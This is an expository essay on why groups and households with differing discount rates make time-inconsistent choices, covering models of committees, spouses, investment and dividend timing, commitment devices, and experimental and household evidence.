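For example, suppose a committee of three has discount rates of 1, 2 and 6 percent, and weights proportional to those rates, so that a permanent gain counts equally for everyone. It spends 3 percent of its fund each year, the average of the three rates. A committee that could bind its successors would also start at 3 percent, but would have them cut the share to 1.6 percent after 50 years and eventually to 1 percent. Without that power, no successor reduces the share, because each one gives the impatient member full weight again.

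With logarithmic utility, a naive committee would also spend 3 percent forever, so foresight makes no difference. An outsider could not detect any inconsistency, because the fund's spending looks the same as that of one person with a constant discount rate of 3 percent. Millner and Heal prove that for any γ of 1 or more, the fund's spending matches that of some person with a constant discount rate. If γ is above 1, this person's discount rate rises with the fund's return. A higher return makes saving less attractive to the committee than to an individual, because the committee's successors will spend part of the proceeds sooner than it would like.

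The committees could vote on current spending instead of adding up members' utilities. Members would then have to predict later votes, but the median member's plan would still win every time, as in the daily votes on a shared stock described earlier. The fund would pay out 2 percent a year under this rule.

All three members care about the same fund, so one can express the effect of switching from adding up to voting as a permanent change in public spending. The switch is equivalent to an 81 percent increase for the member with a rate of 1 percent, a 10 percent increase for the median member, and a 21 percent cut for the impatient one. By the committee's own weighted measure, it is equivalent to a 16 percent increase. The best constant share by that measure is 1.8 percent a year, and the median member's 2 percent happens to be close to it.

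Millner and Heal show that a majority always prefers the voting outcome to the committees' outcome, whatever weights the committees use. Whether voting also does better by the committees' weighted measure depends on the mix of discount rates. With logarithmic utility and the same kind of weights, it does better whenever the median rate lies between the harmonic mean and the ordinary average, as in the example. A few very impatient members raise the average, and so raise spending by a committee that adds up its members' weighted utilities, but they do not move the median. If the rates were 1, 5 and 6 percent, voting would raise spending from 4 to 5 percent a year and do worse by the committees' measure.

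By the same measure, voting does better under logarithmic utility if the committees' views on pure impatience vary as widely as those in Drupp and colleagues' survey. For a higher γ, voting does better when the fund's return is low, with very large gains below about 2 percent, and adding up does better at higher returns. The size of these gains is somewhat doubtful, because many experts recommended rates at or near zero. Those rates bring the harmonic mean down to about 0.00001 percent, and anyone with such a rate counts faster spending as an almost infinite loss. The direction of the result under logarithmic utility is more reliable, because it requires only that the median lie between the two means.

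Voting is attractive here because the committees have no better option. According to *Resolving Intertemporal Conflicts* (Millner and Heal, 2014), if a group can commit itself, an efficient plan can always make every member better off than voting would.

### Consistent spouses in an inconsistent household

A household can be time-inconsistent even if its members are equally patient. *Time-Consistent Individuals, Time-Inconsistent Households* (Hertzberg 2016) models two spouses who have the same constant discount factor, share all their wealth, and agree on how much the household should save in total. They care about each other, but each values their own enjoyment more than their partner's.

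Private consumption causes the problem. If one spouse spends a dollar on restaurant lunches, that spouse gets all the enjoyment. If the spouse saves the dollar, both will spend it later. Each spouse therefore gets a lower return on saving than the household does, and spends too much. Shared goods such as housing don't cause this distortion, because both spouses benefit whether they spend the money on the house today or later.

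Hertzberg considers a couple who live for 50 years, spend half their budget on private goods, and give their own utility three times the weight of their partner's. In the first year they spend about 23 percent more than they would under the plan they both want. (The paper prints 33 percent, but its formula cannot give more than 25.) In each of the last five years they consume less than half of what they would under that plan. They would give up 4.4 percent of their initial wealth to commit to it.

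Illiquid assets, which economists often recommend to people who struggle to save, can make the couple's problem worse. Suppose money earns no interest and a watch gives one unit of enjoyment this year and half a unit next year. The couple together should pay at most 1.5 for it. A completely selfish spouse would pay up to 2, because the other spouse will spend half of any money left in the joint account but can't spend the watch. If both spouses reason like this, they may race to turn their savings into jewelry and cars, and would be better off if no such goods existed.

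Separate accounts solve the problem only if neither spouse expects to support the other. If one might lose a job and the other would then help out, each saves less, knowing that some of their savings may end up shared. Hertzberg finds that couples facing large risks of this kind prefer a joint account, because it insures them and separate accounts would hardly improve their saving.

Overspending by a household is therefore not good evidence that its members differ in patience. The remedy also depends on the cause of the overspending. Updating the welfare weights would not help Hertzberg's couple, because they do not differ in patience.

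### When to invest

The committees decide how much to spend at every date, but many groups face a single irreversible decision, such as when to build a factory. Ebert, Wei and Zhou (2018), in *Discounting, Diversity, and Investment*, an earlier version of their work on weighted discount functions, find that greater diversity delays such investments and leads groups to take more risk.

A standard model of investment under uncertainty shows why the delay occurs. A project costs 100 million dollars. Its value fluctuates without a trend, and the owner can invest at any time. The owner should wait until the value reaches a threshold well above the cost, since the value might still fall. With discount rate r and yearly volatility σ, the threshold is

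100a/(a − 1), where a is the positive solution of a(a − 1) = 2r/σ².

At a volatility of 20 percent, someone with a discount rate of 2 percent should invest when the project is worth 262 million dollars, and someone with a rate of 10 percent should invest at 156 million. A sophisticated group that weights both equally sets its investment threshold using the average of their two values of a. At that threshold, waiting a moment longer would not change the group's average valuation.

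The group invests at 183 million dollars, while a single person with the average rate of 6 percent would invest at 177 million. The group waits longer because *a* rises more slowly at higher discount rates, which means a spread of rates lowers its average. In this example the effect is small compared with the disagreement between the members, whose preferred thresholds are more than 100 million dollars apart.

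### When to pay dividends

A firm's managers face a similar choice when shareholders discount at different rates. They can pay out cash now or hold it in reserve to keep the firm from running out. Cao and colleagues look for an equilibrium in which the firm keeps cash up to some threshold and pays out everything above it.

If the planner adds up the shareholders' valuations, exactly one such equilibrium exists for a firm with steady expected profits and constant volatility. An earlier model capped the rate at which a firm could pay dividends. As the cap rises, that model's threshold approaches the threshold in this equilibrium, so the result does not depend on allowing sudden large payments.

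Cao and colleagues also consider the cautious planner mentioned earlier, whom they call ambiguity-averse. The approach comes from *On time-consistent equilibrium stopping under aggregation of diverse discount rates* (2023), which applies it to a group deciding when to stop a process. The planner transforms each valuation by a concave function before averaging, so low valuations count for more. Whether an equilibrium threshold exists depends on the function.

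With a logarithm or a power function, no threshold works. Suppose the firm has far more cash than the threshold and pays out the excess. All shareholders receive the same large sum, and the differences between their valuations are small by comparison. This makes the planner less cautious, and a less cautious planner wants a larger reserve, so it would rather stop paying before the firm's cash falls to the threshold. But if the firm starts with little cash, the planner is more cautious and again favors the lower threshold.

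An exponential function avoids this because a payment to everyone reduces the weight on each shareholder's valuation by the same percentage, so the relative weights don't change. There is then a single equilibrium threshold, as long as the planner is not too ambiguity-averse.

The table applies these formulas to the paper's main numerical example, in which shareholders discount at 3 or 7 percent. The last column gives the discount rate at which a single owner would choose the same threshold.

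| Shareholders and planner | Cash threshold, in years of expected profit | Equivalent single rate |
|---|---|---|
| All at 7% | 7.0 | 7.0% |
| Half at each rate, ambiguity-averse planner | 8.2 | 5.2% |
| Half at each rate, planner adds up | 8.8 | 4.5% |
| All at 3% | 10.5 | 3.0% |

More patient shareholders raise the threshold, and ambiguity aversion lowers it because the impatient shareholders have the lowest valuations. If all shareholders discount at the same rate, ambiguity aversion has no effect. A planner who adds up the shareholders' valuations behaves more patiently than someone who discounts at the average rate of 5 percent, for much the same reason that the divided group invests late.

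### What can hold a group to its plan

A group has an advantage over a single person with the same discount function because, when the group is tempted to drop a plan, some of its members usually still want to keep it. On the second day of the chore, delay would leave Constantine 3.75 units better off but Patience 3 units worse off. Under the earlier rule that a plan stands until everyone wants to change it, Patience will refuse to delay, and they will clear out the cellar as planned.

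American law protects retirement savings by requiring both spouses to approve withdrawals from many retirement plans. Hertzberg notes that this rule dates from 1984 and cites a study by Saku Aura that found it increased saving. A constitution that requires a large majority for amendments works similarly, provided enough people still support the original plan.

Such a rule is less effective if members can pay each other. Constantine could offer Patience something worth 3.5 units to agree to a delay, and both would gain. The plan would still fail, but the payment would compensate Patience.

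Contracts with outsiders have a related weakness. The household could promise a neighbor a payment that would cost it 1 unit if the cellar is not clear by tomorrow evening. This is more than the household's average gain from delay, which is less than 0.4, but the penalty works only if the neighbor cannot or will not renegotiate. The neighbor gets nothing if the household does the chore on time, and so has every reason to accept a smaller payment tomorrow and cancel the contract.

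The group could also delegate the decision, but it will not get the compromise from someone who discounts exponentially and is free to choose. Anyone with a discount factor above two thirds would do the chore today, and anyone with a lower factor would leave it to the last day. The group has to give the delegate both authority and instructions, and must be unable to change those instructions the next morning. Delegation to one person is more useful for the wealth fund, where a manager with a constant discount rate of 1.8 percent would serve the committee much better than its own successors would, although not as well as a binding plan.

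Locking money away limits later spending only if nobody can borrow against it. *Government Policy with Time Inconsistent Voters* (Bisin, Lizzeri and Yariv, 2015) describes voters with self-control problems who put their savings into illiquid assets. Later, they want to spend more and support politicians who will borrow on their behalf. The government's debt undoes the commitment, so people lock up even more of their wealth, which adds to the demand for debt.

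Lizzeri and Yariv (2017), in *Collective Self-Control*, ask which decisions such people should make together. Their voters are individually inconsistent, unlike Constantine and Patience. They can centralise the purchase of costly commitment, the timing of consumption, both or neither. Welfare is highest if they centralise either everything or nothing. If they vote only on consumption, nobody buys any commitment, presumably because one person's locked savings would hardly affect what the majority later decides to spend. In the 2015 version, *Collective Self Control*, voters who centralise only commitment buy less of it than those who centralise everything. Those who want more commitment than others under one arrangement may even want less than others under the other. A person's vote on a commitment device therefore reveals little about their self-control unless we also know who will make the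 later decisions.

### Who gains, and who may reasonably refuse

In the chore example, committing to tomorrow helps one member of the household and hurts the other. A sophisticated household would otherwise do the chore today, so the commitment leaves Constantine 2.5 units better off and Patience 2 units worse off. A naive household would otherwise wait until the last day, so the commitment leaves Patience 2.4 units better off and Constantine 1.88 units worse off. The gain exceeds the loss in both cases, but the member who loses has good reason to object unless the other offers compensation.

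Which member objects to a commitment device depends on what the group would do without one. The more patient member can be expected to oppose the device in a household that foresees its reversals and to support it in a naive household, which does not foresee them. The naive household as a whole would pay nothing for the device, because it expects to keep its plan anyway.

*Collective commitment*, an article in the Journal of Political Economy, identifies cases in which commitment has no value to a group. It considers groups whose decisions lead to an inefficient outcome and who can commit to a different policy at the start. If power at the start matches power in the later decisions in a particular way, any agreement the group can reach will lead to the same outcome as no agreement. This condition fails when preferences are time inconsistent, and commitment can then improve the outcome.

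A group may also refuse commitment because circumstances can change. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the cost of doing the chore tomorrow will be 30 instead of 15. A binding promise to do it tomorrow now has an expected cost of 10.73 from today's point of view, so the household does better to act today at a cost of 10. A promise that lets the household wait until the last day if tomorrow's cost doubles has an expected cost of 9.78, which is better than either. But this exception is safe only if somebody can check the cost, because otherwise the household will claim every time that the chore has become too hard.

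The case for refusing a commitment is strongest when it binds people who had no part in making it. Constantine and Patience will both still be there tomorrow, and each can ask for something in return for agreeing, but the later members of a wealth fund's committee have no chance to bargain with its founders. The founders would consider it a mistake for their successors to keep spending 3 percent a year. Like the later generations in Millner and Heal's oil story, the successors can object that the founders' plan gives too little weight to the impatient among them. They might still accept a constant limit of 1.8 percent, because every committee, including theirs, would rather all committees kept to it than all spent 3 percent.

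## What experiments and household data show

The theorems show what follows if a group adds up its members' utilities, votes or defers to one person, but not which of these real people do. Experimenters have studied this by asking one person to choose for a group and by letting groups decide together. A few economists have also looked for signs of time inconsistency in what couples buy and save.

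### One person choosing for three others

In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) had subjects act as planners. Three quarters were present-biased, fewer than 2 percent were time consistent (in the strong sense that includes stationarity), and roughly a third chose as if they added up everyone's payoffs. The 2011 working paper reports the same results and describes the design in detail.

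Sixty subjects at a UCLA laboratory each made 38 choices between two sets of payoffs for a group of three. After every round, a computer paired the subjects at random and gave each a role in the group. Each subject earned whatever their partner's choice assigned to that role. Because subjects' choices never affected their own earnings, they had no selfish reason to favor one member over another. They earned $39 on average, plus $5 for showing up.

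In the experiment, tokens of three colors stood for three dates and their exchange rates stood for discounting, so nobody had to wait for anything. For a member with discount factor δ, a blue token was worth 1 cent, a red one δ cents and a grey one δ² cents. The table gives the payoffs in one pair of choices, in which the first two members had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9 and the third always received the same amount.

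| Option | Member with 0.2 | Member with 0.9 | Third member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: 105 blue tokens | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
| First choice: 160 red tokens | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| Second choice: 105 red tokens | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| Second choice: 160 grey tokens | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

The second choice is the same as the first, but one period later. A planner who adds up payoffs takes the 105 tokens in the first choice but waits for the 160 in the second, as Constantine and Patience's household does with its 10 and 15 units.

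Jackson and Yariv give several reasons for replacing time with exchange rates. A student who receives 20 dollars next month instead of today does not have to delay consumption, because the student can spend savings now and replace them when the money arrives. The answers may therefore reflect the student's bank balance rather than patience. Students are also unsure how much they will need money in a month. Most importantly, some people are present-biased to begin with. If a planner chose inconsistently for such people, an experimenter could not tell whether the inconsistency came from the members themselves or from combining their preferences. Exchange rates give every member constant discounting, so any departure from it must come from the planner.

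Subjects faced two more pairs of this kind, with different starting wealth for the members. They counted as present-biased if they sometimes reversed in the direction of the example and never in the other direction. More than a third of subjects reversed this way in the first pair, so the figure of three quarters includes people who reversed only once. Carelessness does not explain this pattern well, because only one of the 60 subjects gave matching answers in all three pairs. If every subject had tossed a coin for each choice, each would have had a one in eight chance of doing so, and seven or eight would be expected to look consistent.

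The experiment is weaker evidence of how often planners would reverse themselves elsewhere. The discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9 are very far apart, and the rewards lie in the range where adding up the members' discounted values produces a reversal. If the members had been more alike, the same planners might have passed every test.

### What the planners cared about

Other choices in the experiment separated three motives: raising the total, helping whoever gets least, and keeping payoffs equal. When all three favored the same option, 75 to 83 percent of subjects chose it. Only 4 percent of subjects switched when the other option became better for the worst-off member but the other two motives still agreed. Subjects split much more evenly when one option had the higher total and the other was more equal.

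Jackson and Yariv therefore described each planner by a number a between 0 and 1, and assumed that the planner maximises

a × (sum of payoffs) − (1 − a) × (standard deviation of payoffs).

The best-fitting single value of a for all subjects is 0.75. A planner with that value gives up 1 cent of the total only if the standard deviation falls by more than 3 cents. Using 0.75 for everyone predicts about 72 percent of the choices, and fitting a separately for each subject raises that share to 82 percent. Between 15 and 25 percent of subjects cared mostly about equality. The formula fit their choices less well, and those who gave equality the most weight tended to reverse in both directions.

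Most of the present bias thus seems to come from the familiar moral habit of favoring the larger total payoff. In the main sessions, subjects saw only the payoffs in cents, not the tokens, and the choices came in random order, so they had no way to notice that one choice was a delayed version of another. They mostly preferred the set of payoffs with the larger total. In control sessions that showed the tokens and discount factors, subjects chose similarly. This tendency to add up payoffs is an empirical finding, and the non-stationary ranking follows from it arithmetically.

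Jackson and Yariv also tested for voting cycles. They report that cycles were common and closely matched the theory, especially in additional experiments where subjects voted on the streams.

### What choices on a single day can establish

Millner and Heal object that these planners never had a chance to break a plan, because they could not revisit a choice after part of the stream had arrived. The experiment therefore provides strong evidence against stationarity but very little evidence about time consistency.

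A planner who resets the welfare weights in the second period would drop the plan to wait for the 160 grey tokens, while one who keeps to the original calculation would still wait. Both give the same answers on the first day, so the experiment counts both as inconsistent.

The same objection applies to much of the research on individuals. *Patience and Time Consistency in Collective Decisions* (Denant-Boemont, Diecidue and l'Haridon, 2013) summarises studies that bring people back for a second session, which have mixed results. In one, 65 percent of participants were inconsistent, in another 48 percent were consistent, and a third found no sign of inconsistency over short delays.

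### The same groups over eight weeks

Denant-Boemont and colleagues observed groups in the way Millner and Heal's objection requires. They recruited 60 people at the University of Rennes, divided them into 12 groups of five, and kept the groups together for three sessions four weeks apart. In each session, subjects stated how much money at an earlier date would be as good as a fixed amount at a later date. The later amount was 100 euros when they answered for themselves and 500 euros, split equally, when they answered as a group.

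| Session | Pairs of payment dates, in weeks from the first session |
|---|---|
| First, week 0 | 0 or 4; 4 or 8; 0 or 8 |
| Second, week 4 | 4 or 8; 8 or 12 |
| Third, week 8 | 8 or 12 |

The first and second sessions both include the choice between weeks 4 and 8, so comparing the two answers tests time consistency directly. Comparing "week 0 or 4" with "week 4 or 8" within the first session tests stationarity, and comparing "week 0 or 4" in the first session with "week 4 or 8" in the second tests time invariance.

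In each session, one subject in five had a choice carried out, including the delay. The French Treasury guaranteed the payments and sent them by bank transfer. Every payment arrived at least a day after the session, so that the earlier option would not seem safer or more convenient.

A group reached its answer through four anonymous straw polls and a final vote. In each poll, every member proposed an amount and saw the other four proposals. After the vote the group adopted the median amount.

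| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that showed no discounting | 42% | 81% |
| Decision-makers who showed none in at least four of six answers | 30% | 83% |
| Decision-makers whose impatience declined with the delay | 58% | 0% |
| "4 or 8": first session's amount divided by second's | 1.020 | 0.993 |
| "8 or 12": second session's amount divided by third's | 0.967 | 0.991 |

If choices were perfectly consistent, both ratios in the last two rows would be 1. For groups, neither ratio differs significantly from 1. For individuals, the second ratio does. People named amounts about 3 percent lower in the second session than in the third, so they unexpectedly became slightly more patient as the earlier payment drew near. Present bias would have made them less patient. Perhaps subjects came to trust the payments after two sessions.

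Most of the groups did not discount at all. A group that regards 500 euros next month as no better than 500 euros the month after has no discount rate that could change with the horizon or the date, so it will pass tests of stationarity, invariance and consistency. The groups' results on these tests therefore largely follow from their extreme patience and should not be counted as separate findings.

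The theory also does not predict that these groups would reverse themselves. They chose between single payments by taking the median of the members' proposals. The dictator theorem does not apply to single payments. If each member discounted at a constant rate and voted sincerely, the same person would be the median at every horizon, and the group would be as consistent as that person.

### Averaging amounts is not adding up utilities

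Denant-Boemont and colleagues also simulated a benevolent planner who combines the members' individual answers. Four subjects missed later sessions, so the simulation covered only nine groups. The planner's choices violated stationarity, invariance and consistency in about half of the tests, and the researchers take this as a replication of Jackson and Yariv's result.

The resemblance seems superficial. The simulation appears to average the amounts that members named rather than add up their discounted utilities. Constantine would accept 50 units today in place of 100 tomorrow, and Patience would accept 80, so the average is 65. If both dates are a day later, they name the same amounts and the average is still 65. A household that adds up discounted utilities would accept 65 in the first case and 68.5 in the second. Averaging amounts therefore cannot produce the effect in the theorem when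 members discount at constant rates and the waits are equally long.

The simulated planner's inconsistency must instead come from the individuals' own inconsistency. Consistent with this, the planner's ratio for "8 or 12" is 0.961, close to the individuals' 0.967, and both are in the opposite direction from present bias.

### Members with different stakes in waiting

Glätzle-Rützler, Lergetporer and Sutter (2021), in *Collective intertemporal decisions and heterogeneity in groups*, offered members of the same group different rewards for waiting. Their 753 subjects, most of whom took part at the University of Innsbruck in 2016 and 2017, made 20 choices between 10.10 euros today and a larger amount in four weeks. The later amount rose with each choice by 50 cents on a "high" list, 30 on an intermediate one and 10 on a "low" one, reaching 20.10 euros on the high list and 12.10 on the low one.

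All subjects first decided alone. In most treatments, they then joined a group that had to agree on one pattern of choices, which they could discuss in an anonymous chat. Any member could block an agreement, and each was paid according to their own list. The table gives the average number of times, out of 20, that subjects chose to wait.

| Treatment | Alone | Second decision |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects decide alone both times | 15.30 | 15.35 |
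| Three members with the intermediate list | 15.72 | 16.76 |
| Two high lists and one low | 14.59 | 16.54 |
| One high list and two low | 13.33 | 16.54 |
| One high and one low, who can chat but decide separately | 14.73 | 15.23 |

Repeating the task had no effect. In groups with identical lists, the increase in patience was only marginally significant and came entirely from groups with at least one very patient member. In mixed groups, the increase was larger and came from the low-list members. In groups with two high lists, the low-list member went from waiting about 10 times to more than 16, while the others hardly changed. The same pattern appeared when low-list members were in the majority.

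Pairs that could talk but did not have to agree became only slightly more patient, and the low-list members mostly kept to their earlier choices. Pairs that had to agree behaved like the larger groups.

The chat records partly show how the groups reached agreement. In 43 percent of the three-person groups, two members already agreed and the third gave way. In 22 percent the members settled on a compromise, and in 8 percent one person imposed a decision by holding out. Half of the subjects offered to adapt to the others. One-fifth asked the others to be more patient, and one-third accepted such a request.

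The low-list members may have given way because they saw how much another member could gain. Everyone gave up the same 10.10 euros by waiting, but in each choice the high-list member's extra gain was five times that of a low-list member, and so more than that of two low-list members together. A group that added up payoffs would lean towards the high-list member for that reason alone. The data weakly support this explanation, since low-list members who described themselves as more altruistic moved further.

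Participants made all their decisions in a single session, so the experiment measures how patient groups are but not whether they keep to their plans. Members also knew one another's lists, which would be unusual outside a laboratory. The experiment varied the reward for waiting rather than the discount factor itself.

### Why groups that deliberate look so patient

A group that averages its members' discounting should be more patient than some of them and less patient than others. The French groups were much more patient than averaging would predict. If 42 percent of individual answers show no discounting and the computer assigns people to groups of five at random, at least three members will give such an answer in a little over a third of cases. A median vote would produce no discounting that often if members voted sincerely, but 81 percent of the groups' decisions showed none. Many members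 must have voted for something other than their private answer, and Denant-Boemont and colleagues found that more than half of all votes differed from the voter's private answer.

Part of the explanation may be that the straw polls turned the decision into a coordination problem. Members who do not discount all propose 500 euros, whereas impatient members each propose a different amount, so the round number is the obvious one to converge on. Denant-Boemont and colleagues describe a bandwagon effect, and their polls worked quickly, since 88 percent of final votes repeated the last poll exactly.

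People may also be more patient on behalf of others, which would matter for groups because a member of a group of five, for example, decides mostly about other people's money. De Oliveira and Jacobson (2018), in *(Im)patience by Proxy*, cite several experiments in which subjects made more patient choices about money for other people, or for a charity, than for themselves. Kölle and Wenner (2021), in *Is Generosity Time-Inconsistent?*, found present bias when subjects allocated real work over time for themselves, but not when they did so for someone else.

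The voting rule could matter too. Denant-Boemont and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which groups that needed unanimity were more patient than groups that used majority rule. People also tend to discount large sums less than small ones, so seeing 500 euros instead of 100 may have encouraged patience even though each member's share was the same.

Group size may also matter, because couples show the effect less clearly. Glätzle-Rützler and colleagues report that when Carlsson and colleagues asked spouses in rural China to decide together in 2012, the couples' patience was a compromise between the husband's and the wife's. In a 2010 experiment by Shapiro, groups of four were more patient than individuals, but the later papers disagree about whether pairs were.

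None of these explanations contradicts the dictator theorem. A group that always adopts its most patient member's view is following one member, and the theorem allows for consistency in that case. The impatient members got their way less often. In the French experiment, 78 percent of the patient individuals saw most of the group's decisions match their own answers, and none of the impatient ones did.

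### What couples buy and save

Spouses have good reasons to discount the future differently. Jackson and Yariv cite Martin Browning's estimates, based on Canadian couples, that the wife of a 65-year-old man has a remaining life expectancy about 50 percent longer than his.

Adams-Prassl, Cherchye and colleagues (2014), in *Consume Now or Later?*, looked for differences between spouses' discount rates in records of household spending. They used a revealed-preference test to check whether any stable tastes and discount rates would make a household's purchases its best choice at the prices it faced. If a household's purchases failed the test with a single discount rate, they checked whether the purchases would pass with a separate constant rate for each spouse.

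Suppose Constantine buys only wine and Patience only books, and their household spends 100 units a day at constant prices. Under the efficient plan described earlier, it spends 50 on wine on the first day, 38 on the second and 28 on the third. Two discount factors explain this pattern exactly, but one cannot, because a household with a single factor and stable tastes would divide its budget the same way every day.

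Adams-Prassl and colleagues strongly reject a single discount rate for the households in their data, but a theory in which each spouse discounts at a constant rate accounts for the observed behavior. An earlier version of *Consume now or later?* reports that allowing limited differences between spouses is enough to explain the choices of 98.4 percent of the sample.

That percentage overstates how much the data can confirm. The panel was short, and a model with two discount rates can fit a few observations more easily than a model with one. A household can also fail the single-rate test for reasons unrelated to patience. Hertzberg's equally patient spouses, for example, overspend because each values their own enjoyment more than the other's.

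Adams-Prassl and colleagues interpret their results as showing that differences between spouses are a source of time inconsistency in households. Millner and Heal draw almost the opposite conclusion from the same results. The model that fits the data well describes a household that updates its welfare weights and keeps to its plans, like the one that buys less and less wine. The data reject the combination of consistency and invariance.

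Millner and Heal's reading seems more accurate, but the data do not show that the couples had plans and kept to them. The records cover only purchases, so a couple that kept to a plan would look the same as one that renegotiated and ended up making the same purchases.

In the May 2014 version, Adams and colleagues also estimate discount rates for individual spouses and find that couples with more similar rates are older. They interpret the similarity as a sign of a better match. Couples who disagree may be more likely to separate, or spouses may grow alike over the years, and the couples' ages alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

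According to Glätzle-Rützler and colleagues' summary of Simone Schaner's 2015 research in Kenya, couples whose discount factors were poorly matched made less efficient savings decisions. This fits badly with a model in which spouses always share efficiently, though one study concerns spending and the other savings. Inefficient decisions also need not be time-inconsistent, since a couple can stick to a wasteful plan. Researchers cannot randomly assign discount factors to spouses, so poorly matched couples may differ from others in other ways that affect how they save.

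### Which designs could detect a broken plan

| Study | Who decides | Same decision-makers at several dates? | What the design can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson and Yariv | One person for three others | No | Stationarity |
| Denant-Boemont and colleagues | Groups of five | Yes, three sessions | All three properties, for single payments |
| Glätzle-Rützler and colleagues | Groups of two or three | No | Patience |
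| Adams-Prassl and colleagues | Couples | Yes, but without a record of their plans | Whether purchases fit one discount rate or two |
| Kölle and Wenner | One person for themselves and another | Yes | Whether individuals keep to their allocations |

Only the French study observes groups making the same decision at two dates, and its groups were so patient that the test was weak. A more informative experiment would use streams of outcomes, as Millner and Heal propose. The planner would choose between two streams that begin with the same outcome, the group would receive that outcome, and the planner would then choose again between the rest of the two streams.

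Constantine and Patience's first decision could serve as the test. The household receives something today and chooses between 10 units tomorrow and 15 the day after. Today it prefers to wait for the 15. If it takes the 10 units when tomorrow comes, it has gone back to equal weights. If it still waits, it may have updated its weights or it may be following Patience. To tell which, the experimenter would need further choices in which Patience's wishes and the updated weights lead to different decisions. The test would work better with real work, as in Kölle and Wenner's experiment, than with money, because people can't use borrowing to move an hour of work to another day.
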